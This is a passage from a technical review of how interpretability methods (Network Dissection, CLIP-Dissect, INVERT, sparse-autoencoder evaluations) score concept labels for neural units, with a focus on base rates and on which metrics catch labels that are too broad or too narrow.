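In the example, q is 0.117, and the ceiling, the highest score a label could have, is 0.86 for "dog" and 0.17 for "cat". "Dog" wins even though it reaches only 83% of its ceiling while "cat" reaches 88%.

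Network Dissection fixes each unit's firing rate at 0.005 and requires an IoU above 0.04 for a label. If a concept covers a fraction p of the scored pixels, and p is greater than 0.005, the IoU can be at most 0.005 / p. So a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never be a unit's label, even if the unit fires only on that concept.

This limit depends on which images the method counts. Bau and colleagues set the firing threshold on all images but score a concept only on those with a label from its category, such as texture. The limit is therefore 25 times the unit's firing rate on the scored images, which can be higher or lower than 0.5%. In the texture images, a unit that fires on 2% of pixels could get a label for a texture covering up to half of all pixels, while a unit that fires on 0.1% could only get one covering less than 2.5%.

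For colors, the 12.5% limit holds almost exactly, because every pixel has a color name and every image counts. Enlarging the activation grid to the size of the image may shift the firing rate slightly. A color that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore cannot reach 0.04. Eleven color names share all the pixels, so the average color covers 9.1% of them and its score cannot exceed 0.055. For that score to reach 0.04, at least 74% of the unit's firing region must have that color.

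Rare concepts also face a limit. If a concept covers fewer pixels than the unit fires on, its ceiling is p / 0.005, so it must cover more than 0.02% of the scored pixels to win. Suppose 30,000 images of equal size have object labels, roughly the number in Broden's two object collections. An object with the minimum of ten sample images would have to fill about 60% of each one. Few small objects do, so the list includes concepts that can't win unless the unit fires on well under 0.5% of the scored pixels.

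### CLIP-Dissect: a penalty for common concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, build a correction for frequency into the score. Their method needs no annotated images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that estimates how well any text matches any image. CLIP compares every probe image with every candidate, usually the 20,000 most common English words, and the method then looks for the word that best fits the images on which the unit is most active. The score is a weighted pointwise mutual information:

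score = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Here t is the concept, B is the unit's set of top images, p(t | B) is the probability that t describes all of them, and p(t) is the probability that t describes a random set. The weight λ sets how heavily the score penalizes frequent concepts.

The role of λ is easier to see with counts in place of CLIP's estimates. The first probability then becomes PPV and the second becomes the base rate. Since PPV = Se × p / q,

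log PPV − λ log p = log Se + (1 − λ) log p − log q

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. At λ = 0 the ranking follows PPV, and common concepts get the full advantage of their base rate. At λ = 1 the base rate drops out and the ranking follows sensitivity, as it does with lift. In the dog and cat example, "dog" leads by (1 − λ) log 5, so it wins at any λ below 1, ties at 1 and loses above 1. At λ = 0.6, a concept ten times as common as its rival can win even if its sensitivity is up to 2.5 times lower.

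Setting λ to 1 introduces the well-known bias of pointwise mutual information toward rare items. Suppose the candidates include a dog breed with two images in the data, and the unit happens to fire on both. The breed's sensitivity is 1 and its lift is 8.6, so it beats "dog" at 7.7 even though it accounts for only 2 of the 117 firings. A long list of rare concepts will almost always contain a few like this. In this case, a slightly lower λ prevents the problem, because the breed beats "dog" only if λ is above 0.97.

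Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 0.6 for the basic version, which uses each unit's top 28 images, because this setting worked best on units with known labels. Their preferred version, SoftWPMI, uses 100 images, gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones, and sets λ to 1.

Both versions estimate p(t) by averaging over the top images of all the units in the same layer, rather than over the whole probe dataset, so p(t) measures how often a concept fits what these units respond to. Adding a thousand dog photographs to the probe data would leave p(t) unchanged if none of them were among any unit's top images. But if a layer has many dog units, the penalty on "dog" rises for all of them, so a unit's label can depend on which other units are labeled alongside it.

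The main test used the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier, each with a known class. The table shows how often three of the scores found the exact class name.

| Probe data | Cosine similarity | Basic version | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 15.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 46.2% |

These results don't show that the frequency penalty causes the improvement. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity does badly because it gives too much weight to images on which the unit is barely active. A rank-based score with no frequency penalty reached 89.8% on the ImageNet images, higher than the basic version. The ImageNet validation set also has 50 images of every class, so the candidates' base rates are equal and a penalty has little to correct.

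Replacing the ImageNet probe images with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, halved SoftWPMI's accuracy. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. CLIP gives every word some probability for every image, so SoftWPMI could identify a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection cannot do this, because IoU is zero for a concept with a base rate of zero.

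### INVERT: a minimum share of the data

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, score labels by AUROC, treating the concept as the ground truth. Their method, INVERT, can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so a label might be "dog OR llama". The candidate concepts in their main experiments were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each covering 0.1% of the validation images, and 473 broader categories.

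Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUROC usually went to a single class rather than a broader concept. This happens because a broad concept's AUROC is the size-weighted average of its parts' AUROCs, when each part is measured against the broad concept's negatives. The best part therefore scores at least as high as the whole. Scoring that part alone adds the other parts to its negatives, but this barely changes its AUROC if they are a small share of the data. The two-image breed likewise has an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.935 for "dog". Narrow concepts are also more likely to score highest by chance, because AUROCs based on few positives vary more.

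Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum concept fraction, α, which excludes any label that covers a smaller share of the images. At α = 0.2%, a single ImageNet class no longer qualifies. Raising α changed the label of one unit in an image classifier as follows:

| Label | Share of images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
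| recreational vehicle OR truck, but NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle, but NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three describe large vehicles, and the data don't determine which α is right. The minimum also makes the label depend on the base rate again. A unit that detects one breed of dog can't be labeled with that breed if the breed is too rare in the probe data, and the same α would exclude different concepts in another dataset.

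INVERT and Network Dissection often disagree. Bykov and colleagues applied both to a network trained to recognize scenes, with the same images and single-concept labels, and scored the winning labels on both metrics. The averages over all units in two layers were:

| Layer and method | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, label chosen by IoU | 0.058 | 0.84 |
| Layer 4, label chosen by AUROC | 0.006 | 0.90 |
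| Layer 3, label chosen by IoU | 0.012 | 0.55 |
| Layer 3, label chosen by AUROC | 0.0007 | 0.88 |

In layer 3, the labels chosen by IoU score little better than chance on AUROC, and the labels chosen by AUROC have almost no overlap with the regions where the units fire. We would expect this if AUROC tends to choose rare concepts, whose maximum IoU is low. But base rates may not fully explain it, because IoU compares regions within images, whereas INVERT averages a unit's activation over the whole image.

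### Labels that change with the probe data

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether changing the dataset changes the labels. They ran Network Dissection on a scene classifier, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two of the collections that make up Broden. Of the 123 units they labeled, 60 got very different labels from the two collections.

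| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | tv (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible, and they mention base rates, such as dogs appearing in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. But they didn't test base rates separately. The collections also differ in their lists of concepts and kinds of scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 60 changes came from base rates.

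Some of these units might respond to two unrelated things, such as pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. That argument is weaker than it looks, because if horses are rare in ADE20k, "horse" will have a low IoU there even for a unit that fires on every horse.

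Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar changes with two other methods. One represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The other method explains a classifier's decisions by the concepts in the image. It listed "dog" among the top concepts for the class "corn field" with Pascal data but not with ADE20k data. They advise using probe data that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible if the aim is to describe how a unit behaves on such data, but it doesn't remove the advantage of common concepts.

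Training data can also show a concept mostly in one setting. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. A unit that fires on every beach would have a sensitivity of about 0.75 for "leatherback turtle" even if it didn't respond to turtles. If "beach" isn't a candidate label, "leatherback turtle" could well win.

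Adding a little data can expose such a mistake. INVERT labeled one unit "African chameleon" on the ImageNet validation images. Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with written watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and included both kinds of text as candidate labels. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. INVERT could not have chosen this label before because the earlier data had no annotations for Chinese text.

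For language models, the evidence is more mixed. van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on four text collections and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between features that persisted across collections. On the smaller model, the share was only 3% for simulation scores and 15% for detection scores. On the larger one, it was 16% and 41%. This instability was not visible in the averages, as the mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections. Even for two collections of general web text, the Pile and C4, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped less than they would by chance. These two collections are probably too similar in concept frequency to explain the low overlap, so much of it is likely to be sampling noise.

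*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more reassuring result. Many features of an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model were less active on a different text collection, but those still active were generally as interpretable as before. The two findings are compatible, because the scores of individual features can change greatly while the general level of interpretability stays stable.

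Yan and colleagues propose measuring a label's stability by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the probe data and repeating the labeling on each. This gives each unit a set of plausible concepts instead of one. The method measures sampling noise well, but every sample has roughly the same base rates as the original data. If the data had 100 dogs and 20 cats, nearly all the samples would give "dog" and the label would look stable, but "cat" would look just as stable if the counts were swapped.

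Researchers who train a classifier to read one concept from a layer's activations usually avoid the problem by balancing the data so that half the inputs have the concept. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) describes this practice and notes that the field has largely overlooked questions about probe data. Balancing works for one concept at a time, but someone comparing a thousand overlapping concepts on the same images can't balance them all.

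### Searching for a feature instead of a concept

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, search in the opposite direction, starting with an annotated concept and looking for the sparse autoencoder feature with the highest F1. They count a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Their autoencoders use image data from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and have dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. The annotations come from CUB, which has bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labeled with 80 types of object.

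In this search, the base rate p is the same for every candidate feature, but the firing rate q varies. F1 cannot exceed 2 × min(p, q) / (p + q), which favors features that fire about as often as the concept occurs. Firing rates also depend on dictionary size, because most of these autoencoders allow about 32 active features per image. The average feature fires on up to 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 features and on less than 1% in a dictionary of 4,096.

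A bird photograph in CUB has 32 attributes on average, so the average attribute has a base rate of about 10%. A dictionary of roughly 300 features would have the same average firing rate. Two of the four autoencoder designs, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, matched the attributes best at sizes 256 and 512. The similar rates may be part of the reason, but they can't explain why a third design, TopK, did best at 2,048.

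**Larger dictionaries inflate the score.** Klotz and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained autoencoder with random weights. Its average F1 rose steadily with dictionary size on both datasets and both vision models, because more candidates produce more accidental matches. So at each size, they subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's. A longer list of candidate concepts should inflate the scores of unit labels in the same way, so a similar baseline would help there too.

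Subtracting the untrained autoencoder's score also removes part of the base rate's effect, because that score includes chance agreement with the same attributes. A feature that fires at random on 10% of images has an F1 of about 0.10 for an attribute with a base rate of 10%, but only about 0.02 for one with a base rate of 1%. However, the subtraction corrects the average over all attributes, so a common attribute's F1 is still not comparable with a rare one's.

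Several features can share a concept. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, so neither matches "striped belly" well. Klotz and colleagues developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit to combine such features. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, removes the images on which that feature fires from the positives still to find, and searches again. It stops when another feature no longer raises F1 or when it reaches a limit, normally three features. The combined detector fires if any chosen feature fires. Choosing each feature by a version of F1 weighted toward precision worked best overall, and the combinations generally matched the annotations better than single features did. Taking the features with the highest individual scores worked much worse. With ten features, one autoencoder scored 0.08 this way and 0.34 with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit.

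The search failed on "purple underparts", a rare attribute. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's training data had too few examples for it to learn a feature for the attribute. The F1 search might also have caused the failure. This autoencoder had 256 features, so the average one fired on up to 12.5% of images. If an attribute is present in 0.5% of images, a feature that fires this often can't have an F1 above 0.08, even if it fires on every image that has the attribute. Ranking the same features by AUROC would help distinguish the two explanations.

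**Changing one attribute tests whether a feature matches its label.** A feature can get a high F1 by responding to something that often occurs with the labeled concept. The top four images for the feature matched to COCO's "sports ball" all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make image pairs that differ in one respect. The bird pairs change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and the COCO pairs remove one type of object. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 for birds and 2,534 for COCO.

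Their score, TAPAScore, records whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears:

TAPAScore = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

Each change is 1 if the features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing happens. A perfect score is therefore 2 for the bird pairs and 1 for the COCO pairs, where the first term is always zero. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero. Three older interpretability measures were worse at telling trained autoencoders from untrained ones. One hardly distinguished them, another failed to do so on the bird data, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

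A better F1 didn't guarantee a better response to the edits. With CLIP data from CUB, the TopK design matched more attributes as its dictionary grew to 2,048, but its TAPAScore peaked early and fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders, F1 and TAPAScore rose together on CUB. On COCO, they were nearly unrelated for combined features and negatively related for single ones. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, although the decline in TAPAScore was milder with DINOv2, and one design kept improving on CUB up to the largest sizes.

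Each pair shows a scene with and without the attribute, so the attribute's rarity in ordinary photographs no longer lowers the score directly. Rarity can still lower it indirectly, by affecting which features the F1 search matches to the attribute. If the search picked the wrong features for purple underparts, the test will show only that those features don't respond, even though another feature might.

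The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. Features matched to unedited attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the bird data. One case in five is a lot for a test meant to isolate a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of the switching may come from flawed edits, since a blind check rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

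## Which metrics detect a label that is too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it covers more inputs than the unit responds to, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs. It is too narrow if it covers fewer, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most labeling errors in practice are one or the other. For example, a label that names only one of several unrelated things a unit responds to is too narrow, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that fires only on flying birds.

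Some metrics can't detect a label that is too broad, and others can't detect one that is too narrow. In the earlier example of a unit that fires on pets, PPV gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and sensitivity gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" higher than both.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Each starts with a unit and its correct concept, keeps the unit's activations fixed, and changes which inputs count as having the concept.

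- **Missing-labels test.** Each input that has the concept loses its label with a probability of one half. The result stands in for a concept that is too narrow.
- **Extra-labels test.** Randomly chosen inputs without the concept gain the label, until about twice as many inputs have it. If k of n inputs had the concept, each of the others gains it with probability k / (n − k). The result stands in for a concept that is too broad.

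A good metric should give the altered concept a lower score than the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the share of units whose score drops by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones.

The real units come from eight settings. Four use image classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and cover both output units and units in the last hidden layer. Two use units trained to detect attributes of birds. The last two use the output units of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. Hidden units have no known correct concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU instead.

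The simulated units are ideal, meaning they fire on every input that contains the concept and on no others. Their base rates range from 0.01% to almost 50%.

### Results for 18 metrics

The table shows the share of real units whose score dropped, averaged over the eight settings. The verdicts also depend on the simulated units.

| Metric | Name in the paper | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
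|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC, firing as truth | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Sensitivity | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | misses narrow labels |
| AUROC, concept as truth | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | misses narrow labels |
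| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | Inverse Balanced Accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | misses narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | misses narrow labels |
| PPV | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | misses broad labels |
| AUROC, firing as truth | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | misses broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy, firing as truth | Balanced Accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | misses broad labels |
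| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Correlation (T&R) | 87.8% | 60.3% | misses broad labels |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | Spearman Correlation (T&R) | 80.0% | 59.8% | misses broad labels |
| Spearman correlation | Spearman Correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | misses both |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | misses both |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
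| AUPRC, concept as truth | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, and Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without the concept. A top-and-random sample takes half its inputs from those that activate the unit most, which makes correlation behave more like PPV.

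When a metric drops for close to 50% of units, it usually isn't responding to the change. For example, removing labels at random leaves sensitivity the same on average, so sensitivity drops for about half the units by chance.

AUROC with the concept as ground truth, which INVERT uses, doesn't reliably penalize labels that are too narrow. This helps explain why INVERT needs a minimum concept size. PPV, in contrast, doesn't reliably penalize labels that are too broad. Raters who see only a unit's top images, as in the human check of Network Dissection, are in effect measuring PPV, so they can't tell when a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues note that annotation cost is a main reason for this practice, since PPV requires annotations only for inputs on which the unit fires.

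The two borderline metrics failed only under some conditions. Whether weighted pointwise mutual information failed depended on settings such as λ, the weight of its penalty on frequent concepts. AUPRC with the concept as truth failed only for simulated concepts present in almost half of the inputs, where doubling the labels marks nearly every input as having the concept.

In the missing-labels test, F1 and IoU dropped for only 57% of the Places365 classifier's output units, a poor result that the averages don't show. The firing threshold may be the reason. If a unit fires on a tenth of a concept's images and nowhere else, its IoU is 0.10. Removing half the labels leaves an overlap of 5% of the original concept and a union of 55%, so IoU falls only to 0.09. With such a small difference, chance can determine whether the score drops or rises. Network Dissection's fixed firing rate creates this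 situation for any concept that covers at least 5% of locations.

**The same metrics pass with real categories.** Random labels are a crude model of a wrong concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced each concept with its smallest broader category or its largest subcategory. The five passing metrics still dropped for more than 91% of units. Some failing metrics did better than they had with random labels. When the label was too broad, for instance, AUROC with firing as truth dropped for 52% of units, compared with 17% in the random-label test.

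### Why the penalty vanishes for rare concepts

The failures mostly come from rare concepts. In the missing-labels test, AUROC with the concept as truth dropped for every unit when the concepts were bird attributes, each of which is present in at least 5% of the images. It dropped for only 21% of the output units of the ImageNet classifier, where a single class makes up 0.1% of the images.

The ideal unit shows why. Let p be the base rate of its concept. The missing-labels test removes the label from half of the inputs on which the unit fires, so true positives and false positives each make up p / 2 of all inputs, and there are no false negatives.

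- Accuracy is 1 − p / 2, so it loses p / 2. The loss is 0.25 at a base rate of one half and 0.0005 at one in a thousand.
- IoU is (p / 2) / (p / 2 + p / 2) = 0.5, so it loses 0.5 at every base rate.

Accuracy falls by the number of errors divided by the number of all inputs. IoU divides the overlap by the number of inputs that have the concept or make the unit fire, which shrinks as the concept gets rarer. In the extra-labels test, true positives and false negatives each make up p of all inputs, so accuracy falls by p and IoU again falls by 0.5.

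For a unit that either fires or doesn't, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. When the concept labels are the ground truth, AUROC falls by only p / (4 − 2p) in the missing-labels test, because sensitivity stays at 1 and the false positives are a tiny share of the negatives. The table shows an ideal unit's losses at two base rates.

| Metric | Missing labels, p = 10% | Missing labels, p = 0.1% | Extra labels, p = 10% | Extra labels, p = 0.1% |
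|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, firing as truth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Without noise, even a small drop in a metric's score is enough to rank two labels correctly. On the ImageNet output units, AUROC with the concept as truth dropped by more than 0.0001 for 78% of units in the missing-labels test, but by more than 0.01 for only 4%. Most of these drops are so small that a few wrong annotations could reverse the order.

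Ideal units also make IoU look better than it is. The fixed unit from the earlier calculations has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same two changes have these effects on its scores:

| Metric | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| PPV | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.075 |
| IoU | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.068 |
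| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| AUROC, firing as truth | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.537 |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

IoU drops by half when the label is too narrow, but by only 7% when it is too broad. This unit has 999 false positives for every 80 true positives, so another 100 inputs with the label barely enlarge the union. IoU can therefore be poor at detecting an overly broad label for a rare concept, even though it passes the extra-labels test.

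Correlation falls by about 29% when half of a concept's labels are removed or when a rare concept's labels are doubled. Removing half the labels halves the covariance between unit and concept and divides the concept's standard deviation by about √2. Doubling the labels leaves the covariance almost unchanged and multiplies the standard deviation by about √2.

### Units whose concept is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose correct label they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. With 1,000 units and 1,000 labels, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated correct pairs from wrong ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair scored above every wrong pair, and guessing gives an AUPRC near 0.

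The table shows the average over ten settings and the individual results for two of them. One has only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other adds 400 broader categories, each with its own unit.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, firing as truth | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
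| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, firing as truth | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

PPV works almost perfectly on the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone, but it collapses once broader categories are added. It also does badly on the two sets of units trained to detect bird attributes, scoring 0.40 and 0.11. Spearman correlation does badly throughout, because it is dominated by the ranks of the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor make the unit fire.

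Correlation's lead is convincing because it ranked first or second in nine of the ten settings and third in the other. The results separate the other passing metrics from the failing ones less clearly. Sensitivity failed the missing-labels test but averaged only 0.01 below F1 and IoU. On one of the two sets of bird units, AUROC with the concept as truth reached 0.90, while F1 and IoU reached 0.64.

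This test has two other limits. Its units are either outputs or were trained on the concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically from these. It also pools the pairs from all units, which favors metrics whose values are comparable between units, even though choosing a label for a single unit requires only ranking that unit's candidate labels correctly.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation, a flaw that the averages don't show. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one set of bird units, its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other metrics' results stayed the same. The shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it. They therefore recommend correlation, which subtracts the average first.

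### A stable score or a sensitive one

Correlation, F1, IoU and AUPRC still penalize labels that are too broad or too narrow when a concept is rare, but their values change with the base rate. The scores that stay constant across base rates stop penalizing labels that are too narrow.

A score that doesn't depend on the base rate uses only sensitivity and specificity. Removing labels at random leaves sensitivity unchanged and affects specificity only by adding a few former positives to a large group of negatives. As the concept gets rarer, both values approach those of the correct label, so any score that varies smoothly with them also approaches the correct label's score. The positive likelihood ratio barely changes for a realistic unit either. At a base rate of 0.1%, removing half the labels lowers the fixed unit's ratio from 80 to 77.

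A score keeps the penalty only if it measures errors relative to a group that shrinks along with the concept, such as the unit's firings. But a constant false positive rate then lowers the score more as the concept gets rarer, even if the unit and the label are both fine.

In the earlier dog and cat example, the unit responds equally to both animals, and "dog" scores higher on IoU because dogs are more common. Both labels are too narrow, but "cat" leaves out more of the firings. IoU correctly measures how well each label covers the unit's activity in that dataset, but the higher score for "dog" doesn't mean the unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats.

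Choosing among labels of different breadth for one unit on one dataset requires a score that is sensitive to breadth, and correlation has the best evidence for this use. For comparisons of the same unit and label across datasets, the score shouldn't change with the base rate. AUROC meets this requirement when the concept is treated as the ground truth.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining metrics with opposite weaknesses. The harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy passed both tests in the two settings where they tried it, and it matched correct pairs about as well as F1. But it still changes with the base rate, because the version that uses firing as the truth does.

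A metric's insensitivity to missing labels can be useful when the annotations are incomplete. Some evaluations use an image generator to produce examples of a concept and count all images from an ordinary dataset as negatives, although some contain the concept. These evaluations mostly use AUROC with the concept as truth or the mean activation difference, which the missing labels hardly affect. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring only sensitivity on the generated images and measuring PPV separately on real ones.

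### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Oikarinen and colleagues explain their results partly by saying that AUROC is a poor choice for imbalanced data, in which one class is much more common than the other, while AUPRC is designed for such data. This view is common in machine learning, but several statisticians and biomedical researchers reject it. Their arguments are mostly about comparing classifiers for one fixed target. Feature labeling instead compares targets for one fixed unit, so not all of their arguments apply.

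**The case for precision and recall.** *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) simulates classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier found 500 positives in both datasets, but it had 160 false positives in the balanced dataset and 1,600 in the other. Its precision fell from about 76% to 24%, while its point on the ROC curve stayed the same because its sensitivity was 50% and its false positive rate was 16% in both datasets. Two of the simulated classifiers also had the same AUROC of 0.8 but different AUPRCs, because one put far more positives at the top of its ranking.

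The choice of metric also mattered on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. The test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the higher AUPRC, at 0.106 against 0.054.

For labeling, this argument favors precision whenever people will read a label as a description of what the input contains when the unit fires. Someone who sees the "dog" unit fire wants to know how likely the input is to contain a dog, which AUROC alone doesn't measure.

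*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) replies that AUROC hides nothing, because anyone can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve and the base rate. Its simulations tested three classifiers at base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, with 1,000 repetitions. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same on average across base rates, while its AUPRC changed drastically.

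They also tried to correct AUPRC by subtracting its chance level, dividing by it, or rescaling the range between chance and 1. None of these worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the classifier. For the fixed unit, AUPRC is 1.8 times the chance level at a base rate of 50% and 60 times at 0.1%, so division does not remove the effect of the base rate.

How much this objection matters for labeling depends on what counts as the truth. If the concept is the truth, AUPRC has a different chance level for each candidate label, such as 10% for "dog" and 2% for "cat", which distorts comparisons even within one dataset. If the unit's firing is the truth, the chance level is the unit's firing rate, which is the same for all its candidate labels. This second version passed both tests, but the objection still applies when comparing units that fire at different rates.

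Adding negatives leaves AUROC stable only if they resemble the existing ones. Richardson and colleagues showed this with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding randomly chosen negatives didn't change the program's AUROC, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it and left AUPRC the same. Probe data with many inputs unrelated to a concept can raise AUROC in the same way.

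Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for users who care mainly about the top of the ranking. It covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. A 10% limit is far too high for a unit that fires on 0.5% of inputs, so a labeler would have to set a much lower one.

**What the two areas reward.** McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both scores as averages over the positives. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) the share of all inputs that score above t. Then

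AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

AUROC gives all false positives the same weight, while AUPRC gives more weight to those ranked near the top, where q(t) is small. Suppose there are 50 positives among 1,000 inputs. Moving the highest-ranked positive from second place to first raises AUPRC by 0.01, while moving the tenth-highest positive from place 101 to 100 raises it by 0.00002. Either move raises AUROC by 0.00002.

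McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how much each kind of error matters, and AUPRC for tasks such as information retrieval, where false positives among the top results do a lot of harm. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found the claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain it.

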